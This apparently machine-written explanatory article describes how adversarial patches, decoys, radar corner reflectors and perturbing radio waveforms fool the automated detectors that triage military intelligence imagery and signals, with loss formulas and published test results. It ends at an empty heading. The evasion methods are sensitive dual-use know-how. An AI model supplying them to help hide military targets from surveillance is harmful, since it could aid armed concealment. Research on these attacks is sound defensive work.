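# Deceiving automated intelligence analysis

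## How machines came to read intelligence before people do

Intelligence agencies gather images, radio and telephone signals, recordings and documents, and turn a small part of this material into reports for governments and armed forces. Practitioners call the raw material "collection." Agencies have long gathered more than people can look at, so software now does much of the first reading. It marks vehicles in satellite pictures, picks telephone calls out of other traffic, transcribes speech, and translates foreign text into English. Automatic sorting that determines which items a person will see, and in what order, is called "triage."

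Deceiving automated intelligence analysis means arranging objects, signals or data so that the software analysing them makes errors that benefit someone. The deceiver plants or hides the signs, and the defender is the side whose intelligence system reads them. Armies have used dummy tanks, camouflage nets and false radio traffic for generations, but these had to fool a trained person. When software sorts the material first, an object it passes over may never reach an analyst, even if a person would have recognised it easily. A false object that the software flags still takes up an analyst's time, even if the analyst dismisses it within seconds.

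### Why agencies automated the first look

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones filmed more than the available analysts could watch, and some footage was never reviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The explainer also reports that in 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite imaging company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's pictures. Taken literally, that means Maxar's pictures alone would require about 31,000 analysts. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the American military and intelligence services, has a little over 15,000 professionals for all its work, as its deputy director, Markham (2026), told Congress. The Maxar figure is a company officer's estimate, and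 much of the earth's surface doesn't need daily inspection, but there would still be too few analysts even if the estimate were far off. The gap is also widening, as NGA's director, Bredenkamp (2026), expects the volume of data the agency takes in to more than triple by fiscal year 2032.

Human fatigue was another reason. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, on the people who used to watch surveillance video for up to 16 hours a day: "They get lazy, they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things." Comparing a fallible model with an ideal analyst ignores these lapses.

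Automation came earlier to intercepted signals, where it was harder to avoid. One radio channel carries signals from every mobile phone in a cell, and one optical fibre carries the traffic of thousands of strangers, so a machine has to examine every item to find the wanted one. The deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States, says in GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* that the agency has built AI into its systems for decades. In September 2026, its cybersecurity chief still wanted more. He told a conference that "volume has always been a problem" and that AI might let the agency "triage so much more" (Defense One, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, 2026).

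### From sensor to report

When a satellite photographs an airfield, some information is lost before any picture exists, because collection managers choose where to point the satellite and it records nothing that happens outside the frame or between passes. Ground systems then turn the sensor's readings into an image, fix its position on the map and compress it, which may remove some fine detail. NGA still keeps a great deal of data, with more than 290 petabytes in one commercial cloud according to its then director, Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*.

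Next, software typically cuts the image into small squares, or chips, and runs a detector over them. Unlike a classifier, which only labels an input, a detector also locates the object within it. For each candidate, the detector produces a box, a label such as "bomber", and a score. Candidates that score below a set threshold raise no alert. The image is kept, but in the analyst's queue, an airfield with a bomber the detector missed looks the same as an empty one.

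The surviving detections become what NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes as tip-offs and alerts to systems, collectors and analysts (GEOINT is short for geospatial intelligence). There are still too many for people to read. Whitworth spoke of "millions of detects" a day and of using AI to sift them, so a second layer of software sorts the output of the first. Engineers call such a chain a pipeline. If an analyst checks a detection, it appears on a screen as a yellow box, which the analyst accepts or rejects. The report that follows gives a type of aircraft, a place and a time, but usually leaves out the score and the candidates that fell just short of the threshold.

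A telephone call takes a different route, which the National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) divides into five steps: extract, filter, store, analyse and disseminate. Extraction turns the intercepted signal into a digital stream and separates the call from everything else on the channel. The filter then compares the call with a "discriminant", a precise description of what to keep, such as "all telephone calls from France to Yemen", one of the council's examples. The system stores matching calls in a database and discards the rest within minutes or hours.

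Analysts hear a stored call only if a database query returns it. They generally start from a "seed", such as a telephone number already linked to a threat, and search for whoever has been in contact with it. Agencies increasingly rely on language software to process what was said. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) includes the analysis of intercepted communications among the military uses of such software, and the civil-liberties group ACLU of Florida notes that the NSA uses AI to support its human linguists. The agency then reports the conversation in a few sentences of English, normally masking the names of any Americans.

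A defender who doubts a detector can run a better one over last year's pictures and may find an aircraft that the first one missed. The defender can't do the same with calls that the filter discarded, because they are no longer there to search.

### Project Maven and the product no person touched

The best-documented case of this change is the Pentagon's Project Maven. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the Pentagon launched the project in 2017 to apply machine learning to surveillance video and had it in operational use by early 2018. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, then became the main contractor.

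The Pentagon began dividing the work in 2022, so the name Maven now covers two things. NGA Maven, which NGA has run since January 2023, consists of computer-vision models and tools that find and label objects in imagery and video. Maven Smart System is Palantir's platform, which combines those detections with radar, signals intelligence, documents and the positions of friendly forces on a single map, and lets users move from a detection to choosing a weapon. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson, cited by CSIS. A model in NGA Maven therefore determines whether an object is there before Maven Smart System combines that finding with other evidence, and a user can assign an aircraft to bomb the object soon afterwards.

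In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, Croxton (2026) quotes Stanley as saying that the platform replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems. Staff used to carry detections between such systems by hand, which was slow but gave someone a chance at each handover to ask whether the detection made sense.

Markham counted more than 30,000 active users of NGA Maven in March 2026, compared with the 20,000 Whitworth had given ten months earlier. The figure of about 80,000 for Maven Smart System is a projection rather than a count, which CSIS based on Palantir's claim that its user base doubles every six months. Markham also testified that automated tools do about 30 percent of NGA's basic analytic work, and that military commands report finding objects up to 80 percent faster in some cases. These figures measure speed and volume. None gives an error rate, either in ordinary use or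 against an opponent who is trying to cause errors. NGA started a programme to accredit models for reliability, and had accredited two by May 2025.

In 2025 the agency began to circulate intelligence that no person had handled. These products have a border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT". Whitworth said the label includes a matrix showing whether a machine only sent out the product or also interpreted the image. Software fills in the label too. He said the label was meant to let commanders, the defence secretary and the president "possibly ask additional questions", and he thought that targeting, warning and the safety of navigation might still need a human to double-check. Full automation helps a deceiver because it removes the one stage at which a person might have noticed that an aircraft on a runway was a plywood decoy.

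During 2026 the system became central to American operations. CSIS reports that US forces used Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. In March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the department to make it a program of record, meaning a permanent item in the defence budget, by the end of September, and to move its administration from NGA to the Pentagon's AI office. Every regional command was already using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) quotes an official saying in August that the department was still evaluating "programmatic options". By September the system's uses included logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron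 Stanley*. In late November the Coast Guard was pursuing it too, according to Harper (2026) in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*.

A former senior defence official, speaking to DefenseScoop about the hurried transition, asked how the department could know that the system was as secure as it should be. The official answer to such worries is human oversight. NGA intends to become an "AI first" organisation while keeping people in the loop "on decisions that matter the most", as Bredenkamp put it in Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). Leaving one chip out of a million unflagged can determine whether a person gets to make such a decision at all, even though it hardly looks like an important decision itself.

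### How a deceiver makes a model err

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology classifies attacks on machine-learning systems in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the latest version of its taxonomy. Evasion means causing a trained model to make mistakes by changing its input, for example by painting a roof or putting a net over a truck. Poisoning means changing the data a model learns from so that it makes mistakes later. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a fault that appears only when a chosen sign, called the trigger, is present. A model with a backdoor can therefore pass every ordinary test.

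Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the model, including its weights, the internal numbers produced by training. A black-box attack is made without that full knowledge. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*, which summarizes the taxonomy, describes black-box attackers as having limited access. In laboratory work this often means they can submit inputs and see the outputs, but someone trying to deceive a classified detector may not be able to do even that.

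Evasion has a general form. Let x be the original input, y its correct label and f the model. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. The deceiver looks for a change d that solves

maximise L(f(x + d), y), with d in S

where S is the set of changes the deceiver can actually make. In a digital experiment S may simply be a limit on how far any pixel can move. On an airfield it depends on the area of the roof and the paints in the store, and the change has to go on working when the sun moves and the satellite passes at another angle.

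A white-box attacker uses gradients to find d, just as training uses them to adjust the model's weights. The gradient gives, for every pixel, how much the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss, whereas training changes the weights to lower it. After each small change, the attacker moves the result back inside S if it has left, recalculates the gradient and repeats the process.

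A toy model shows why tiny changes can be enough. It multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and reports a vehicle if the total is above zero. A certain truck scores 0.8. The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. A person would hardly notice, but the total falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, so the model no longer reports a vehicle. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.01. Using the gradient makes the attack a hundred times stronger because every small change moves the total in the same direction. Real models are not simple sums, so the attacker has to proceed in steps.

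### Hiding, decoys and the analyst's time

Someone trying to deceive a detector can hide real targets so that it misses them (false negatives) or use decoys so that it reports targets that aren't there (false positives). An attacker can use the same mathematics for both, including to find a change that makes the detector classify a patch of bare concrete as an aircraft. A plywood aircraft may also work as a decoy, without any mathematics, if it looks enough like the aircraft in the training pictures.

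An example with invented numbers shows how each error reaches the analyst. A detector searches 1,000,000 chips, of which 100 contain a real target. Its recall, the share of real targets it finds, is 90 percent, and it raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the empty chips. That makes 90 hits and about 1,000 false alarms. Because real targets are so rare, about eleven in twelve alarms are false on an ordinary day, even with this low false-alarm rate. The analysts have time to review 1,100 alarms, so they check every alarm and see all 90 hits.

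The deceiver now halves the detector's recall, sets out 5,000 decoys that the detector flags 90 percent of the time, or does both. When there are more alarms than the analysts can review, they pick 1,100 at random.

| Situation | Real targets flagged | False alarms | All alarms | Real targets reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 | 90 |
| Hiding halves recall | 45 | 1,000 | 1,045 | 45 |
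| 5,000 decoys | 90 | 5,500 | 5,590 | about 18 |
| Both | 45 | 5,500 | 5,545 | about 9 |

The decoys do more damage than the hiding, although the detector still finds just as many real targets. About 1,230 decoys, or twelve for each real target, would be enough to match the effect of halving recall. The cost depends on the target, since twelve dummy destroyers would cost far more than twelve dummy trucks.

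The result depends heavily on the analysts picking at random. If they instead work down the list from the highest score, decoys that score lower than real targets achieve nothing, but 4,500 decoys that score higher fill the day's quota four times over, and the analysts see no real targets. A deceiver who can tune decoys against a similar detector will try to make them score higher.

Hiding targets is harder to notice than adding decoys. It lowers the daily total from 1,090 alarms to 1,045, a drop that would not stand out because the number of false alarms could easily vary by thirty or so from day to day by chance. A fivefold jump in alarms from decoys reveals the deception, though not which alarms are real. The defender's obvious remedy is to raise the detector's threshold until the queue is manageable again, but this also drops real targets that scored only moderately well, so decoys can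 end up hiding targets too.

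## Hiding objects from software that searches images

An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern computed to make an image model err. Changing every pixel of a picture slightly, as in the toy example of the truck, requires access to the picture. A deceiver who had broken into the defender's network to get that access could do more damage in simpler ways. A patch requires no break-in because it is placed in the physical scene, where the defender's own camera records it. It changes only a small area of the scene, but it can change that area as much as necessary.

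Most of the published tests use cars seen from drones or tall buildings. Their results range from near-complete success to complete failure, and much of the difference depends on how many pixels the pattern covers in the image.

### Computing the pattern

Detectors in the YOLO family give every candidate box an objectness score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object. A patch that lowers the score of every box around a car below the detector's threshold, for instance 0.5, hides the car without making it look like something else.

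Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compute such patches with this loss:

L_i(P) = max(s_i) + δ × NPS(P) + γ × TV(P)

P is the patch, a grid of coloured pixels, and s_i is the set of all objectness scores the detector gives when the patch lies in training picture i. The deceiver adjusts P to make this loss small. The first term is the highest score in the picture. Lowering only the highest score is enough, because once it falls below another box's score, the next step lowers that one instead.

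NPS, the non-printability score, adds up the distance between each pixel's colour and the nearest colour the printer can make. If the patch calls for pure green, (0, 1, 0) in red, green and blue, and the nearest printable colour is (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), that pixel adds √(0.01 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 0.37. Without this term, the printer would substitute its own colours and change the pattern.

Total variation (TV) adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels. It is zero for a sheet of one colour and very high for a fine checkerboard, so the term favours smooth patterns. Woo and Lee set the weights δ to 0.01 and γ to 2.5.

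Smoothing the pattern helps with printing, and it can also make the attack more effective. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, strips laid around a car lowered its objectness by an average of 33 percent with γ, which controls smoothness, set to zero. The reduction was 81 percent with γ at 1 and 47 percent with γ at 40, when the pattern had blurred into almost a single colour. Restrictions normally weaken an attack, but the fine detail lost here was probably useless because the software shrinks each patch to fit a picture only 256 pixels wide.

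A patch computed for one photograph usually fails in the next, so the deceiver trains it on hundreds. Woo and Lee follow the method in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Du and Chen's team pasted the patch onto every car in a training picture, at roughly the size it would have in reality. They then rotated it at random by up to 20 degrees, varied its brightness and contrast, and added noise. They ran the detector, used the gradient to change the patch slightly, and moved on to the next picture. Because the same patch has to work in all the pictures, only features that work despite the variations remain. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation.

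### What the patches did to a car detector

Researchers usually grade detectors by mean average precision, or mAP. They rank a detector's boxes by score, measure the share of boxes that are correct at each level of recall, and average the results over all levels and all types of object. mAP runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the detector misses real objects or when false detections score higher than correct ones.

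Woo and Lee tested three arrangements by pasting patches into photographs of a street. The detector's mAP on the unaltered photographs was 56. They also pasted in random patterns of the same size to measure how much of a patch's effect comes from covering things up.

| Position of the patch | mAP, random pattern | mAP, computed pattern | Objectness lost, random | Objectness lost, computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
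| On the roof | 20 | 6 | 29% | 73% |
| Three strips around the car | 27 | 7 | 21% | 86% |
| Two strips beside the car | 40 | 11 | 16% | 67% |

Woo and Lee attribute the drop in performance mainly to the computed patterns. The objectness figures support this, but the mAP figures for the roof do not, because random noise on the roof accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost. Much of the effect seems to come from covering a car's roof with anything unusual. Woo and Lee also conclude that adding simulated rain, fog and snow to the training doesn't help. Patches trained without simulated weather did lower objectness more in every comparison, but patches trained with it left the detector with a lower mAP in all three positions.

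The outdoor results come from one field test, which Du and colleagues published in 2021. The 11 values in Woo and Lee's table of physical results are also from that test. Du and colleagues printed the roof patch on an A0 sheet (1,189 by 841 millimetres) and put it on grey, white and blue cars. They filmed a street from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

On the street, the roof patch reduced the average objectness score to between 20 and 34 percent of its former value. In the car park, it reduced the score to 21 percent for the blue car, 51 percent for the grey one and 75 percent for the white one. A car that scored 0.9 without a patch would average about 0.18 in the best case and 0.67 in the worst, which is still well above a threshold of 0.5. The strips around the car, which had performed best in the digital test, reduced the score to 43 and 75 percent.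 Woo and Lee attribute the difference to the roof patch moving with the car, whereas strips on the ground depend on exact alignment.

These conditions favoured the attacker. Du and colleagues had full (white-box) access to the detector, YOLOv3 from 2018, and trained each patch on hundreds of pictures of the place where they tested it. An attacker without access to the detector would have to develop the patch on a substitute, which usually makes it less effective. The outdoor tests also compared patched cars with bare ones, so the figures include any effect that a sheet of plain paper would have had.

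### RAND's Jeep in the desert

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) describes a harder test, which a team at RAND, an American research organisation, ran in the California desert. A drone filmed a Jeep, with and without patches on it, from heights of up to 400 feet. The team used three versions of a detector called Faster R-CNN, one trained on satellite pictures, one on aerial photographs of cars, and one on drone pictures of a Humvee in the desert. When the team added the patches digitally to each model's own test pictures, mean average precision (mAP), a measure of detection accuracy, fell almost to zero. On the real Jeep, the patches interfered with detection at about 100 feet but stopped working above that, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

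*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) appears to describe the same test and reports a worse result. The researchers couldn't find a single frame in which a printed patch worked as intended. The two accounts differ mainly in what they count as an effect. The example in the RAND report shows the detector drawing two boxes on the Jeep instead of one, an error that does little to hide the Jeep.

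In the digital tests, according to Hartnett and colleagues, the larger patch cut the Humvee model's average precision from 0.71 to 0.02, but its average recall only fell from 0.77 to 0.73. The model therefore still found nearly every Humvee among the hundred boxes it could report per picture, but it ranked false boxes on the patch above the real one. For the model trained on aerial photographs of cars, recall fell from 0.62 to 0.01, although an untrained patch of the same size had already lowered it to 0.38. The satellite model had an average precision of only 0.05 before any attack.

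Scale is the most likely reason the attack failed outdoors. The smaller satellite patch was 160 pixels wide in pictures where each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, so in training it represented an object 48 metres across. The team printed it on paper 1.2 metres across, one fortieth of that width. In one digital example, shrinking either the patch or the picture to 89.5 percent of its size cancelled the attack. Hartnett and colleagues trained one patch at varying sizes, from half to double the original, but it did no better.

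The Jeep test therefore shows that a carelessly scaled patch fails, but it does not show how well a carefully scaled one would work. Du and colleagues matched the patch to its real size, and it still had an effect at 60 metres (about 200 feet), twice the height at which RAND's patches stopped working. Hartnett and colleagues conjecture that making patches work across a wide range of conditions would be very hard even with far greater resources.

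The patches' sensitivity to scale also gives defenders a simple countermeasure. Zhang and colleagues recommend enlarging and shrinking each picture before analysis and running detectors at several sizes, since a patch is unlikely to work at every size. This requires more computing and probably produces more false alarms.

### One sighting every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues argue that a patch couldn't protect a moving vehicle even if it almost always worked. They calculate that if a hypothetical patch defeated the detector in 99 percent of frames, the detector would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for good software to track it. They state in an endnote that the estimate assumes 30 frames a second and uncorrelated errors. Under those assumptions, the chance of staying hidden for a minute is 0.99 to the power of 1,800, or about one in 70 million.

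Successive frames of a video aren't independent, however. In a thirtieth of a second the vehicle, the sun and the camera barely move relative to one another, so the detector receives almost the same picture and tends to repeat its error. Suppose the patch works in 99 percent of frames, but its failures come in runs of one second. The vehicle is then detected for a second about every 100 seconds. If the runs last ten seconds, about 17 minutes pass between sightings. In the extreme case, the geometry of the flight alone determines whether the patch works, and the drone misses the vehicle for the whole of 99 flights out of 100 and detects it throughout the other one. A deceiver might accept those odds for a single journey, but not for a missile launcher that has to stay hidden for months.

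Single sightings may be of little use even if errors are independent. Detectors also raise false alarms in single frames, so a defender might require three hits within five frames before raising an alert. An object with a one percent chance of being detected in each frame would meet that requirement about once every hour and a half. The 3.3-second estimate applies only if the defender accepts every single hit, along with all the false alarms. It also depends on having video, since a satellite that takes one picture as it passes gives the detector only one chance.

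### Size, angle and distance

Larger patches hide vehicles better. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.83 between patch size and loss of detection, across a series of patches that also differed in colour, transparency and other settings. Some of this effect is presumably due to larger patches covering more of the vehicle, as with the random patterns on car roofs.

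The best recent measurements of the effects of angle and height come from Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it to see which colours the printer had produced, and restricted the patch to those colours during training. They also limited the patch to the size of a flat panel on a vehicle and removed detail too fine for the camera to record. They then placed a two-metre decal on three vehicles in a simulated city and viewed the vehicles from many directions.

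The decal succeeded in 29 percent of cases against one segmentation model, a type that labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes, when the camera was within 10 degrees of straight overhead. Success fell to 7 percent at 30 to 40 degrees, below 1 percent at 50 to 60 degrees, and zero beyond that. The drop is partly due to foreshortening, which makes a flat roof appear half as long in one direction at 60 degrees, and partly due to training, in which Shrestha and colleagues used only views within 8 degrees of overhead. Training on slanting views might extend the range, but would probably weaken the effect from directly above.

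Height made an even larger difference. With the camera almost overhead, the success rate fell from 69 percent at 19 to 30 metres to 18 percent at 30 to 40 metres, and to 4 percent above 50 metres. The drop at around 30 metres matches RAND's figure of 100 feet, but this is partly coincidence, because a longer lens would raise the limit. The decal's size in pixels is a better measure than height. In the simulated camera's images, the decal spans about 47 pixels when the camera is 30 metres up and about 24 when it is 60 metres up.

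This allows a rough comparison with satellite images. At 30 centimetres per pixel, the A0 sheet that worked for Du and colleagues would cover about four pixels by three, too few to hold any pattern. A patch would have to be about 14 metres across to span 47 pixels, which is too big for a truck but would fit on the roof of a hangar. Zhang and colleagues put the requirement higher, at patches the size of football fields, which would suit only targets that rarely move.

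Large aircraft have more room for a patch than cars do, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reports better results with them. Patches on scale-model aircraft stayed effective for most targets at different angles and distances. Scale models reproduce the geometry of a real scene, but not the haze between an airfield and a distant camera or the glare from full-sized metal surfaces.

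*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) tested patches on life-size cut-outs against software that detects people. As the camera moved away, the patches generally lost their effect, but the detector also found fewer of the people who carried no patch. A defender who keeps the camera far away to defeat patches may therefore miss more ordinary targets.

### Printable decals and whole-vehicle camouflage in 2026

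The new work on decals does not overcome the earlier limits. Shrestha and colleagues also tested four detectors, including YOLOv8, a newer relative of the model Du and colleagues attacked. The decals defeated the detectors in 3 to 7 percent of cases, while an ordinary decal of the same size, with no computed pattern, did so in 1 to 5 percent. The computed pattern never added more than 2.6 percentage points.

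Training a patch over many conditions lets it survive outdoors but also removes most of its power, because few patterns work on every vehicle from every height. One experiment used a separate patch for each of 24 pictures, with free choice of colours, and these patches erased on average 47 percent of the vehicle's pixels outside the area they covered. A single patch trained for all vehicles and views erased 6.5 percent, and the printable version erased 3 percent.

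They then printed the decal and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles. In 21 pairs of photographs taken at equivalent heights within the simulated range, the decal never hid the vehicle. Shrestha and colleagues put the upper bound on its true success rate at 13.3 percent, because a decal that worked that often would still fail 21 times in a row in one series out of twenty. That overstates how much the test shows, since the pairs came from only seven camera positions. Counting each position once would raise the bound to about 35 percent. The detector's confidence barely changed in six of the positions and fell by 0.15 in the seventh, which is some evidence that errors persist while the view stays the same.

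Covering the whole vehicle gives much stronger results in computer tests. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), funded by the US Army Research Laboratory, trains an image generator to repaint vehicles in photographs. One version makes the vehicle look like the ground around it. The other makes it look like something common in that kind of scene, such as grass or trees, so that it needn't be repainted each time it moves. The training rewards the generator for preserving the vehicle's shape, matching the chosen style and lowering the detector's confidence.

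Camouflage cut the average precision of two detectors from about 98 percent to between 11 and 28 percent on aerial pictures from New Zealand. Earlier patch methods had left precision at 88 percent or more on the same pictures. Camouflage made with one detector cut the average precision of three others to between 11 and 39 percent. It also worked on multimodal language models, which are general-purpose AI models that accept pictures as well as text. Their accuracy in judging whether a picture contained a vehicle fell from 96 to about 11 percent.

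The generator makes a new design for every photograph, fitted to its angle and light, and so avoids the compromise that weakened the universal decals. A real vehicle keeps the same paint in every picture, which makes those figures less alarming. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method models neither three-dimensional shape nor changes of viewpoint. They tested it physically by projecting the designs onto small 3D-printed models and photographing them with a phone. The detector's confidence clearly dropped, but each design was again made for a single view.

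They also asked people which method's designs best matched the reference areas, and people chose theirs 53 percent of the time in the first version and 85 percent in the second. The participants were judging style, so the result doesn't measure how easily an analyst would find the vehicle. Still, paint that imitates grass is less conspicuous than a square of bright colours on a roof, and it could work against both software and human analysts. No one has tested whether one design can keep even half of this effect as a drone circles the vehicle.

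### Reflectors that hide vehicles from radar

Synthetic aperture radar, or SAR, builds images from the radar echoes that a moving sensor receives, so it works at night and through cloud. Painting an object another colour does not change its SAR image, so a deceiver has to change the echo. The cheapest tool for this is a corner reflector, which has three metal plates at right angles that send the radar beam straight back. A reflector a foot wide appears as a bright spot large enough to obscure nearby objects.

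Zhang and colleagues simulated using radar reflectors to hide military vehicles from a detector. They trained the detector on an existing data set that places radar images of ten types of military vehicle in larger scenes, and calculated the echo of a one-foot reflector at the centre of each vehicle. These reflectors lowered the detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32 percent, while reflectors scattered at random across the scene left it at 57. In a small search for the best positions for three reflectors, concentrating them near a single vehicle reduced the detector's performance most.

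The team then retrained the detector on images with a reflector at the centre of the vehicle, and its mAP returned to 56 percent. The small reflector had covered only part of the echo, and the model learned to use the rest. Zhang and colleagues expect that a large enough reflector, or a group of them, could obscure a vehicle completely, leaving no echo from it that a retrained detector could use. They didn't test this, and they didn't use a real radar in the experiment.

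Another drawback of reflectors is that they may reveal a vehicle's position even if they keep the detector from identifying it. Bright points in a radar image usually indicate man-made objects, and simple software can find them without machine learning. A cluster of them in an empty field may prompt the defender to have a person look at the image or to send an aircraft with an ordinary camera. Transmitters that send false echoes to the radar could avoid this, but they require accurate tracking of the sensor and can also deceive human analysts, so Zhang and colleagues see no reason to use them only against the software.

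### Retraining, and the decoys RAND left out

The recovery from 32 to 56 percent is the best argument for retraining as a defence. Zhang and colleagues even write that a deceiver can use an attack only once if the defender discovers it, because updating a model against a known example is easy. They estimate that developing the countermeasure takes days to weeks and distributing the new software takes hours. They don't estimate how long it takes to notice the attack, since that depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts.

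The hard part of countering an attack that hides an object is noticing the attack, and a missed vehicle leaves no labelled example for retraining. The researchers in the radar experiment did not have to notice the attack, because they knew where every reflector was. They also retrained the model for reflectors at the centre of the vehicle, the same position as in the attack. A deceiver who learned of the update could move the reflectors or use bigger ones. Retraining works better against something hard to change, such as a pattern painted across a hangar roof, than against a metal corner reflector that two soldiers can carry.

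Zhang and colleagues studied only hiding and left decoys for later work, citing limited time and resources and the sponsor's preference. Their main finding, that these attacks pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies, therefore doesn't cover attempts to flood a detector with false targets. Experiments by Hartnett and colleagues suggest that this may be easier than hiding, because their digital patches produced false objects more reliably than they concealed real ones. When the team photographed the printed patches close up with a phone, the detector reported numerous objects on the paper but none on a bare white wall. However, every false target that an analyst rejects gives the defender a new training example.

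## Misleading software that identifies radio signals and emitters

A crew that hides its vehicle from cameras may still reveal it by using the radio. Even an encrypted transmission shows what kind of equipment sent it, and software can identify the type long before anyone transcribes speech or breaks a code.

An emitter is any device that sends out radio or radar signals. Software can use a received signal to estimate its modulation, which is the way the transmitter varies the wave to carry data. It can match the length, spacing and frequency of radar pulses to a known type of radar. It can sometimes pick out one transmitter among many of the same model, because small differences in manufacturing give each one its own flaws.

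A deceiver can gain from an error in any of these. An eavesdropper who assumes the wrong modulation recovers the wrong bits. If the software mistakes an air-defence radar for a weather radar, the map omits a missile battery. If it confuses two individual radios, a headquarters may seem to have moved.

### Signal samples and noise

A digital receiver measures the incoming wave up to millions of times a second and stores two numbers each time, the in-phase and quadrature (I/Q) values. These are the coordinates of a point on a plane, whose distance from the centre gives the wave's amplitude and whose angle gives its phase. The simplest digital modulation, BPSK, uses two opposite phases for 0 and 1, so its samples cluster around two points. QPSK uses four points, and 16-QAM uses sixteen to carry four bits at a time.

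Hardware flaws distort this pattern. An oscillator that runs slightly fast makes the whole pattern rotate, and a small leak in the circuit moves the pattern's centre away from zero. Receivers correct for such flaws easily, so manufacturers tolerate them.

The signal-to-noise ratio is the power of a signal divided by the power of the background noise, expressed in decibels (dB). At 10 dB the signal has ten times the power of the noise, at 20 dB a hundred times, and at −30 dB a thousandth.

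### Adding a small waveform

The basic attack works like the one on pictures, with signal samples in place of pixels. The change d is now a waveform that the deceiver adds, and a limit P on its energy determines which changes are allowed:

‖d‖² ≤ P

‖d‖² is the sum of the squared sample values. A strong waveform uses up transmitter power, damages the message and is easier to notice.

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018) reports an early experiment, which used a public set of 220,000 synthetic signals to attack a network that sorts signals into eleven modulations. For each signal, Sadeghi and Larsson calculated the gradient towards every wrong label, searched for the lowest power that would produce each error, and kept the waveform that needed the least power. When the added waveform was about as strong as the noise, the network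 could misclassify every signal. This is a larger change than it sounds, because when the signal has ten times the power of the noise, such a waveform has a tenth of the signal's power and almost a third of its amplitude.

This version requires the deceiver to know the signal in advance. Sadeghi and Larsson therefore also computed a universal waveform, by taking the gradients for a sample of signals and finding the direction they had most in common. At a tenth of the signal's power, it cut the network's accuracy by half. A waveform developed on a different network worked about as well, even when they shifted it in time. However, they added the waveforms directly to the classifier's input, as if the deceiver already controlled the eavesdropper's receiver.

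### Keeping the message readable

Unlike a car roof with a deceptive patch, a radio signal altered to fool a classifier must still be readable by its recipient. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, therefore measured both how often the eavesdropper's classifier failed and how many bits the deceiver's own side received wrongly.

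An attacker with direct access to the classifier could push its accuracy below random guessing by adding a waveform with a tenth of the signal's power. Ordinary noise needed about six times as much power to do the same. The next experiment simulated a sender that adds the waveform to its own transmission. For BPSK, a waveform with 40 percent of the signal's power brought accuracy close to zero without noticeably increasing bit errors, but only when the signal was over 30 times as strong as the noise.

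At a more ordinary ratio of 10 dB, the sender using a deceptive waveform 8 dB below the signal needed about 60 percent more power to keep its bit error rate the same. An eavesdropper receiving the signal at 10 dB would still have recognised BPSK a fifth of the time. The extra power makes the transmitter easier to detect and locate.

Attacks corrupt the message more easily when the modulation is denser. The sixteen points of 16-QAM are so close together that adding a waveform with 40 percent of the signal's power corrupted about 16 percent of the bits, even without noise. Flowers and colleagues found that in many such cases the attack would hurt the intended recipient more than the eavesdropper.

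### The path to an unknown listener

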